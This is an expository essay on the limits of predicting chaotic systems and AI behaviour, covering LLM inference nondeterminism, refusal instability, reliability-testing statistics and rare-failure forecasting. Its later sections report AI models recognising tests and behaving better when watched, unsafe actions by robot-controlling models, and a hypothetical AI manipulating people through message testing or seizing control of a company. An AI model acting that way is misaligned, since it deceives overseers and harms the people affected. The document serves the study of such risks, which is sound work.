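The horizon formula has no term for the forecaster's intelligence. Suppose people can forecast 161 trades ahead in a market where L = 0.1 per trade. An AI with data a thousand times more precise can forecast 230 trades ahead, which is only about 43% further, though the extra trades may be worth a lot of money. Intelligence can still help a forecaster find a better model or notice that some other quantity is easier to predict.

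An AI trying to predict a person faces a system that may be chaotic on very short timescales. AI Impacts describes an experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs, in which errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Measuring such a network to one part in a billion would allow a forecast of only 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. In whole brains, electrical recordings are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Neurons also move in and out of chaos. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells, activity is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the rabbit smells an odour it has learned.

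AI Impacts infers that an AI could not manipulate someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. This is plausible when the person's response depends on chaotic brain activity. However, advertisers and fraudsters manipulate people without simulating their brains, and an AI could too. It could send ten versions of a message to a million people to find out which works best, and adjust its approach to a particular person after every reply.

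People who try to predict an AI face the same limit when its behaviour depends on customers, markets or the weather. But they can read the model's stored state exactly, which an AI studying a brain cannot do. That makes e = 0, so the formula sets no limit, however large L is. The remaining source of error inside the machine is rounding that differs between runs, and researchers have to measure how much a language model amplifies it.

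### Can an agent calculate its own horizon?

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines the limit from chaos with a limit from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a proof system is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and has proofs a computer can check, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in it. Ganguly's new proposition is that an agent that reasons with such a system cannot compute its own prediction horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Ganguly does not claim to extend Gödel's theorem or chaos theory.

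The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent predicts its environment using a model of limited precision.
2. Its horizon is the longest time for which every prediction, from every possible starting state, stays within the tolerated error.
3. To find the horizon, the agent must decide for every length of time whether its predictions stay accurate that long.
4. This resembles the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no single program can do in every case.
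5. If the agent's model includes its own reasoning, the agent must also prove facts about itself, which Gödel's work shows it cannot always do.

Ganguly presents this as a proof sketch, and it has gaps. Showing that two problems are alike does not prove that one is as hard as the other. A proof would have to show how a method for computing horizons could be used to solve the halting problem, which Ganguly does not do.

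The paper also assumes that the prediction error is always at least C × e × exp(Lt), where C is a constant. This cannot hold for all times if the system's states stay within bounds. In the doubling rule, two states can never be more than 1 apart, but with C = 1 and e = 10^-7, the assumed minimum error is 1.68 at step 24. The assumption also undermines the comparison with the halting problem. If the error had to grow like this, an agent that knew C and L could calculate a time by which its predictions must have failed, so it would have only a finite number of steps to check.

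The general conclusion may still be true. An environment could have a chaotic part that is too small to matter and becomes large only if a certain program halts. An agent that predicts everything except the chaotic part will eventually fail if the program halts, and will otherwise stay accurate forever. A method that gave the right horizon for every such environment would solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

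Even a complete proof would provide little information about any particular agent. Weather forecasters estimate their horizon by running a model several times from slightly different starting states and seeing when the runs diverge, and an AI agent could do the same. The result also does not prevent someone else from estimating the agent's horizon by comparing its past predictions with what happened. Ganguly suggests that the growth of errors in language models' long chains of reasoning may be an example of finite prediction limits, but gives no experimental evidence.

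### Computational irreducibility

A system can be hard to predict even without measurement error. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to work through every step.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour contains 1, the cell's next value is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's current value. Otherwise, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour's current value. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the next row contains 111 and the one after that 11001. The starting row is known exactly and there is no rounding, but the middle cell goes through the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on without any obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectures that finding its value far down the sequence takes about as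 much work as running the rule to that point.

The doubling rule, by contrast, is chaotic but has a shortcut. If the starting number is known to be exactly 0.3, the value after a million steps must be 0.8, because the values cycle through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and a million is divisible by four. Prediction is limited by precision for the doubling rule and by computing time for Rule 30. A faster computer would therefore help only with Rule 30, and better measurements only with the doubling rule.

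Irreducibility also applies to only some questions about a system. The pattern in Rule 30 grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can work out that it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without computing the steps in between. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarser automata likewise reproduced some systems' large-scale behaviour without the details, though there is no general test for when such a simplification exists.

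Developers can learn a language model's answer in advance by running a copy of it, even if the computation is irreducible. But running the copy takes as much work as running the original, which matters when there is no time to spare, as when an agent has to respond to a stock price within a millisecond.

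## Measuring how rounding changes what a language model does

A developer who runs an exact copy of a language model on the same prompt may get different text, even with random sampling turned off, because rounding makes the token scores differ slightly from run to run. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, so the same scores would always produce the same text.

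### From a sum to a sentence

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the result. Language models commonly calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three decimal digits of precision. Each token's score depends on a huge number of sums.

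In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of addition varies mainly because the server's workload varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. People often blame the chip's parallel units, which finish their work at unpredictable times, but the usual software for running a language model adds in a fixed order for a given workload. The same set of requests therefore gives the same answers, but users can't see each other's requests, so the variation looks random to each of them.

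Rounding usually changes a token's score too little to matter, unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model continued the same text in two runs. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run. That word became part of the input for everything that followed, so the two answers could become very different.

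Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City", both of which are correct.

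### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with seven or eight billion weights, under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using greedy decoding. Changing the set-up had the largest effects on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write such long working, the standard deviations were 1.71 points and 211 tokens.

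With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, and a model with an even chance of solving each one would vary by about nine points through luck alone. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, even though over 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups. In these tests, rounding acted much like random sampling. It made individual answers hard to predict but had little effect on averages over many questions. However, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy could vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at a temperature of zero.

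More precise arithmetic removes most of the variation. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the DeepSeek model's MATH500 answers diverged, and its AIME accuracy didn't vary at all. But this doubled the memory and time needed. They also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than working in 32 bits throughout. They didn't test models with more than 70 billion weights, which may behave differently.

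### Is a language model chaotic?

If language models were chaotic in the usual sense, the Lyapunov exponent would give the prediction horizon. The evidence on whether they are differs between the calculation of a single token, ordinary text generation, and a model that feeds unrounded numbers back into itself.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied a single pass through the network. They took the embeddings of a prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the network, and shifted them by tiny amounts. They found three regimes:

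- In the stable regime, the shift is so small that it disappears in rounding and the output stays exactly the same.
- In the chaotic regime, rounding errors dominate, and the output changes by about as much whichever direction the shift takes.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough for the network's real response to outweigh the rounding errors.

The researchers measured instability by shifting the embeddings in many small steps. At each step, they divided the change in the network's final internal vector, from which it calculates the token scores, by the size of the step. The prompts came from AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and TruthfulQA, which contains factual questions that people often get wrong. They used 100 prompts from each dataset for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and ten from each for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

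| Model and prompts | Mean instability | Median instability | Largest drift of the final vector | Smallest gap between the top two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.00029 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.00034 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.00010 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.50 |

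The means are enormous because the steps are tiny. If the vector changes by 0.0001 after a step of 10^-10, the instability is a million. Most steps changed nothing, which is why the medians are zero, and even the largest drift was small. The top token also kept a clear lead, since a gap of 0.50 makes it about 1.65 times as likely as the next token.

To test a case without such a lead, Islam and colleagues shifted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal scores, then tested a fine grid of points around that position. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of pairs of neighbouring points had different winners. A straight boundary between the two tokens would have given less than 1%, and choosing the winner at random would have given 50%. This close to a tie, the only way to know which token will win is to repeat the calculation with the same rounding. Few real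 prompts are so close to a tie, so the 16% figure doesn't apply to prompts in general. Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains many failures of multi-agent AI systems, but they didn't run any agents.

In ordinary generation, choosing a token removes much of the rounding error. If two runs choose the same token, both continue from exactly the same stored embedding, much as a small voltage error doesn't change the state of Turing's discrete-state machine. Small differences remain only in the internal values the network keeps from earlier tokens.

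Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting runs under greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first. During that stretch the internal difference could even shrink, giving a negative exponent. Then one token changed and the runs quickly separated. They also limited how many previous tokens the network could attend to. At some intermediate limits, the altered prompt passed out of range before any token had changed, and the texts never diverged.

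They regard this sensitivity as a sign of chaos. But the differences grew in jumps, exponential curves fitted them poorly, and they could not get a robust estimate of the overall Lyapunov exponent. Instead, they counted the tokens before the first difference. They used only one model for these experiments, but used a second, Phi-4-mini, to repeat their analysis of how differences pass through the layers.

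A simpler calculation fits this pattern better than the horizon formula. If each token has a probability q of being so close to a tie that rounding changes it, two runs stay identical for n tokens with probability (1 − q)^n. When q is 0.001, this is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens but less than 0.01% for one of 10,000, which would help explain why reasoning models vary so much. Higher precision that makes rounding errors ten times smaller should reduce q about tenfold, so the runs should agree for about ten times as long, whereas in a chaotic system the same improvement adds only a fixed number of steps.

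A model's behaviour changes when its output isn't rounded to a single token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, so the input never grew. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

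Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of a model with half a billion weights twice each, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. Chaotic loops amplified the rounding difference at about the rate expected from their exponent, while most periodic loops damped it. Samples of 20 to 24 loops of each kind from three larger models, the largest with 70 billion weights, behaved similarly. But this contrast depended on 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the two runs of almost every loop, including the periodic ones, separated within a step or two.

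These loops differ from ordinary generation, but some newer reasoning methods also feed continuous values back into the model. Jones tested one of them, Soft Thinking, on 256 school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of its answers, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning. Soft Thinking got only 22% to 30% of these problems right, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning, so the difference in how many answers change may be smaller where Soft Thinking works well.

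### When different wording means different conduct

For safety, a change of wording matters if it leads to a different action or gives someone help that the model should have refused, and many changes do neither. In another of Jones's tests, three reasoning models wrote out their working using ordinary sampled tokens, and a new batch layout changed between 10% and 22% of their final answers. But none of the 477 answers changed where the model finished within its length limits in both runs.

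A refusal is a clearer case of behaviour, because the first few words of a reply may settle whether the user gets help. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching could change refusals in three models with one to three billion weights. Automatic scoring suggested that batching changed the result for 0.51% of safety prompts. But when Kadadekar read 63 apparent changes, only 17 were genuine, and most of the rest were refusals in different words. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a wider test of 15 models, the automatic rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%. The models whose text changed most often also tended to change their refusals most often, so developers can use unstable wording as a warning sign.

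In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found much higher rates. Four models with seven to twelve billion weights each responded to 876 harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether they had refused, partly complied or fully complied. Even at a temperature of zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels in five runs. Across all temperatures, 18% to 28% did. These percentages aren't comparable with Kadadekar's, because Larsen ran each request more often and counted partial compliance separately. Some of the changes also came from the judge's errors, and Kadadekar's manual check suggests that such errors can account for most of the apparent changes when the real rate is low.

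The unstable requests were mostly ones where the right response was unclear. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. This is reassuring about the clearest cases, but borderline requests can be dangerous too, and people can send them repeatedly. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting help at least once.

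With agents, different wording can lead to different commands. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The final messages matched exactly in less than 5% of comparisons. The sequences of tools the agents used were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details the agents gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69.

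Agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where their sequences of tools were most consistent between runs, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. Yagubyan found no significant link between success and differences in the details given to the tools, and calls such differences benign. That is reasonable when one run searches for "Alice" and another for "alice". But when an agent pays invoices, the details include the amount and the account number, so two runs could use the same tools in the same order and pay different people.

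Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. Ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the runs produced one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% where they produced four or more. Part of this gap arose because harder questions led to both more varied sequences and more mistakes.

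Rerunning an agent can therefore help forecast when it will fail. For three of the four models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, but left roughly four questions in ten unanswered. The fourth model barely improved. This method can't detect mistakes that an agent makes every time. On between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, the agent behaved consistently but gave a wrong answer, although some of those answers differed from the official one only in wording.

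Both studies used random sampling, at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7, so they show how much agents vary in normal use but don't isolate the effect of rounding. Agents would not be fully repeatable even with sampling turned off. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what a tool returns can also lead an agent to take different steps.

### Making runs reproducible

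Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition for each request no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, instead of falling into 80 versions. Kadadekar tried a similar mode on 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to batching. With the standard software 22 of the results changed, compared with none in the reproducible mode.

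Making the software reproducible slows it down. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The team hadn't put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a reproducible mode based on this work to SGLang, another program for running language models. A different type of chip or version of the software may still round differently, so reproducing a run can require the same chip type and software version as well as the same calculations.

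Rounding can also affect behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's attempts and another calculates how to update the weights, and the two may round differently. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's rewards collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical results, or when the team corrected for the mismatch mathematically.

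Reproducible runs are useful for investigating past incidents. Suppose a forged invoice leads a company's payments agent to send money to a fraudster. If the company has kept the weights, the software, the seed and everything the agent read, including the replies from its tools, investigators can replay the run and see the same actions. They can change one line of the invoice to test whether that line misled the agent, or check whether a proposed fix would have prevented the payment. An outside auditor could also replay the run to confirm that the model produced the actions in the company's records.

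But making the agent reproducible doesn't let the company predict how it will respond to an invoice it hasn't seen. Turing's number program was fully repeatable too, but its reply to a new number was still hard to guess. A model that always refuses one version of a harmful request may always comply with another. Removing the variation can also hide how close a decision was. If "Sorry" has a probability of 50.1% and "Sure" has 49.9%, a reproducible model using greedy decoding will start with "Sorry" every time, just as it would if the split were 99.9% to 0.1%. Testers can tell these cases apart by reading the probabilities, or by turning sampling back on and running the prompt many times.

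## Working out what tests can establish

Running one prompt many times shows how often a model fails on that prompt. To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers need many different cases from conditions like those it will be used in. If they find no failures, they can still use simple arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

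Suppose a system that never changes fails with probability p in each use, independently of every other use. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. So after n trials without a failure, testers can put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence.

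This means that a system with a rate above 3/n would pass such a test less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 3/n isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
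| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To be 95% confident that a system will cause no more than one failure on average over some period, testers therefore need three times as many clean trials as the number of times people will use the system in that period. This is easy for a system that people will use a hundred times and very hard for a popular chatbot. The company with the payments agent makes 120,000 payments a year, so it would need 25 years of clean payments to show a failure rate below one in a million, unless it tested the agent on simulated invoices.

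A test is still useful if the system fails once or twice. One failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. But if developers change the system in response, strictly speaking the count starts again, because they are now testing a new system.

Testers also have to be careful about what they count as a trial. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, notes that an agent's errors at different steps are positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 tasks of 100 steps each without a mistake. Those three million steps count as only 30,000 independent trials, so they show that fewer than one task in 10,000 goes wrong. Similarly, 1,000 copies of an invoice that differ only in the date may count as little more than one trial.

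### Why testing could not certify flight software

A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

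In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such requirements. If a system fails once in 10^9 hours, a single unit would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Running 1,000 units at once would shorten this to 114 years. For 95% confidence that the system met the requirement, testers would need three times as many hours, all without a failure.

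One way to save time might be to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They calculated that, if the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Rare bugs take the longest to find, and fixing each one improves the program least. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

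Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder for everyone. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. The same objection applies to using one language model to check another, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

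Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence a clean record should give someone who starts with no opinion about the system. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate that the chance it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. People who have good evidence before the test can be more confident, but most of their confidence then comes from that evidence rather than the test. A developer's record doesn't help enough either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that it will do so again.

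In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and thought its basic message still held, but they objected to being cited as having set a numerical limit on how dependable anyone can show a system to be. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation was realistic and whether testers could recognise a wrong answer.

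This describes the testing of language models well. A million copies of an agent could together run for 10^9 hours in about six weeks, given funding for the computers. But another model often has to judge the results. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal that kind.

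### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Under the 3/n limit, a success in which the system only just avoided failure counts the same as one in which it was nowhere near failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each trial by measuring how close it came to failure.

Testers can estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response will show some unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. A tester who tried the request once would almost certainly see a refusal, but the request still has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and some other request may have a much higher one.

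Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = k/n^c

where k and c are constants. The formula draws on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values approach one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, which leads to this formula, but other types would not. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate.

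Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above 10^-2, and one in 100,000 above 10^-1. The testers probably never saw the model comply, but they can forecast that among 100,000 users, somebody will find a request that works about one time in ten.

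Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models and test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

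An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten either way is imprecise, but it is more useful than assuming that a failure nobody has seen will never happen. A bigger problem is that Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of responses to every query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a less compute-intensive way to estimate the probability of a harmful response in any wording. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and always to queries of the same kind as those in the test, whereas real attackers change their approach when a request fails.

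A later test, in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), was less favourable. They used prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

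The method assumes that the highest scores keep following the same curve and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, while a million prompts from users will include about ten. If the other prompts in the test contain no information about the trick, no forecasting method can predict its effect from them.

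Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst risk scores in the deployment set, and train the model to make the forecast more accurate. To stop the model from becoming predictably bad, they allow only changes that lower the risk scores. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and it lowered the worst risks about as much as training directly against them. Developers rarely train models to be predictable in this way. However, the training set must contain the rare kinds of input, so the method offers little protection against a trick that nobody has thought of.

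### When conditions change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can still predict when people know that the conditions of use will differ from anything in the tests.

They treat an AI system as an agent that has an internal model of how its decisions affect the world and chooses the decision with the best expected result according to that model. An observer knows what happens after each decision in the original conditions, but can't look inside the agent. Then the conditions change. The agent is weakly predictable in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision has a better expected result under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

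In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Two types have normal blood pressure and three don't. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Which treatment will the AI choose?

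The table shows who recovers, according to two possible internal models.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug (both models) | Recovers with the drug (model 1) | Recovers with the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Abnormal | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Abnormal | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Normal | A or B | A or B | A or B |
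| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Share who recover** | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen. But an AI with model 1 will give treatment B to patients on the second drug, while an AI with model 2 will give them treatment A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was normal anyway, but disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is normal.

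Theorem 1 in the paper says exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change like this, which sets some variable to a known value. The observer should assume the worst about one decision and the best about the other wherever there is no evidence. If the first decision still comes out ahead, the agent won't choose the other. When the observer has no further information about the patient, treatment A can be ruled out if

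P_B(normal and recovers) > P_A(normal and recovers) + P_A(abnormal)

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities under each treatment in the original conditions. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so treatment A remains possible. The same calculation with the treatments swapped doesn't rule out B either.

Now suppose that 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure, and that B cured 80% of them while A cured 30%. The left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37. The observer can rule out A, and since there are only two treatments, the AI is strongly predictable. With these cure rates, the same result holds whenever more than two thirds of patients had normal blood pressure. An observer can therefore make a firm prediction about new conditions if the original ones included enough similar cases and one decision was clearly better in those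 cases.

The theorem assumes that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the original conditions and picks the decision it rates best. It also assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has data on every decision. Bellot and colleagues show that most of these assumptions can be relaxed, but the predictions become weaker. However, the agent's past behaviour rules out nothing if its goal might be entirely different from the one the observer has in mind, or if it learns that something has changed and the change could be anything. Predictions improve if the observer has seen the agent in several environments or knows something about how causes are connected in the new one.

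This gives firmer support to one of the concerns in Arvan's argument, because it identifies which observations would settle the question. But it has a similar weakness, because it counts every internal model that fits the data, however contrived. The observer is also more passive than a real tester. A developer could give a copy of the medical AI made-up records of patients who take the second drug and see what it prescribes. This works as long as the AI treats those records as it would real ones.

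### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and many models can recognise one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and found that leading models scored well above chance. Even the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Models also recognise tests without being asked whether they are in one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The research found these signs in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading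 model because the model so often stated in its outputs that it was being tested.

If a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times. If it recognises a share r of the trials, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use after n clean trials is 3/((1 − r)n) instead of 3/n. With r at 26%, the limit is about 4/n, a small difference. With r at 99.9%, it is 3,000/n, so three million clean trials would show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even this is too optimistic if the system is best at recognising the tests that matter most. A scenario in which an AI could seize control of a company without anyone noticing may look more like a test than a request to fix some code does.

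It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous situations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But these episodes may have differed in other ways. For example, obvious dangers might make a model both more careful and more suspicious. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in the test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so. Overall, the paper found no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes.

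Researchers get better evidence by changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping the situation the same. One method, steering, adds numbers to a network's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a concept. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test, which made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding remarks about being tested to their reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on their answers. The remarks themselves may matter little, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test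 results.

Testers can therefore use evidence from inside the network to estimate how many trials the model recognised as tests, including those where it didn't say so. They can also suppress the recognition and run the trials again. To check that this works, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data a program uses, to its code in tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards treating tests as real use made it add fewer hints. The researchers knew how this model would behave outside tests because they had trained that behaviour into it, but testers don't have this knowledge about ordinary models. Internal signs of recognition can also be misleading, because a detector may respond to a prompt's format rather than to whether the model takes the prompt for a test.

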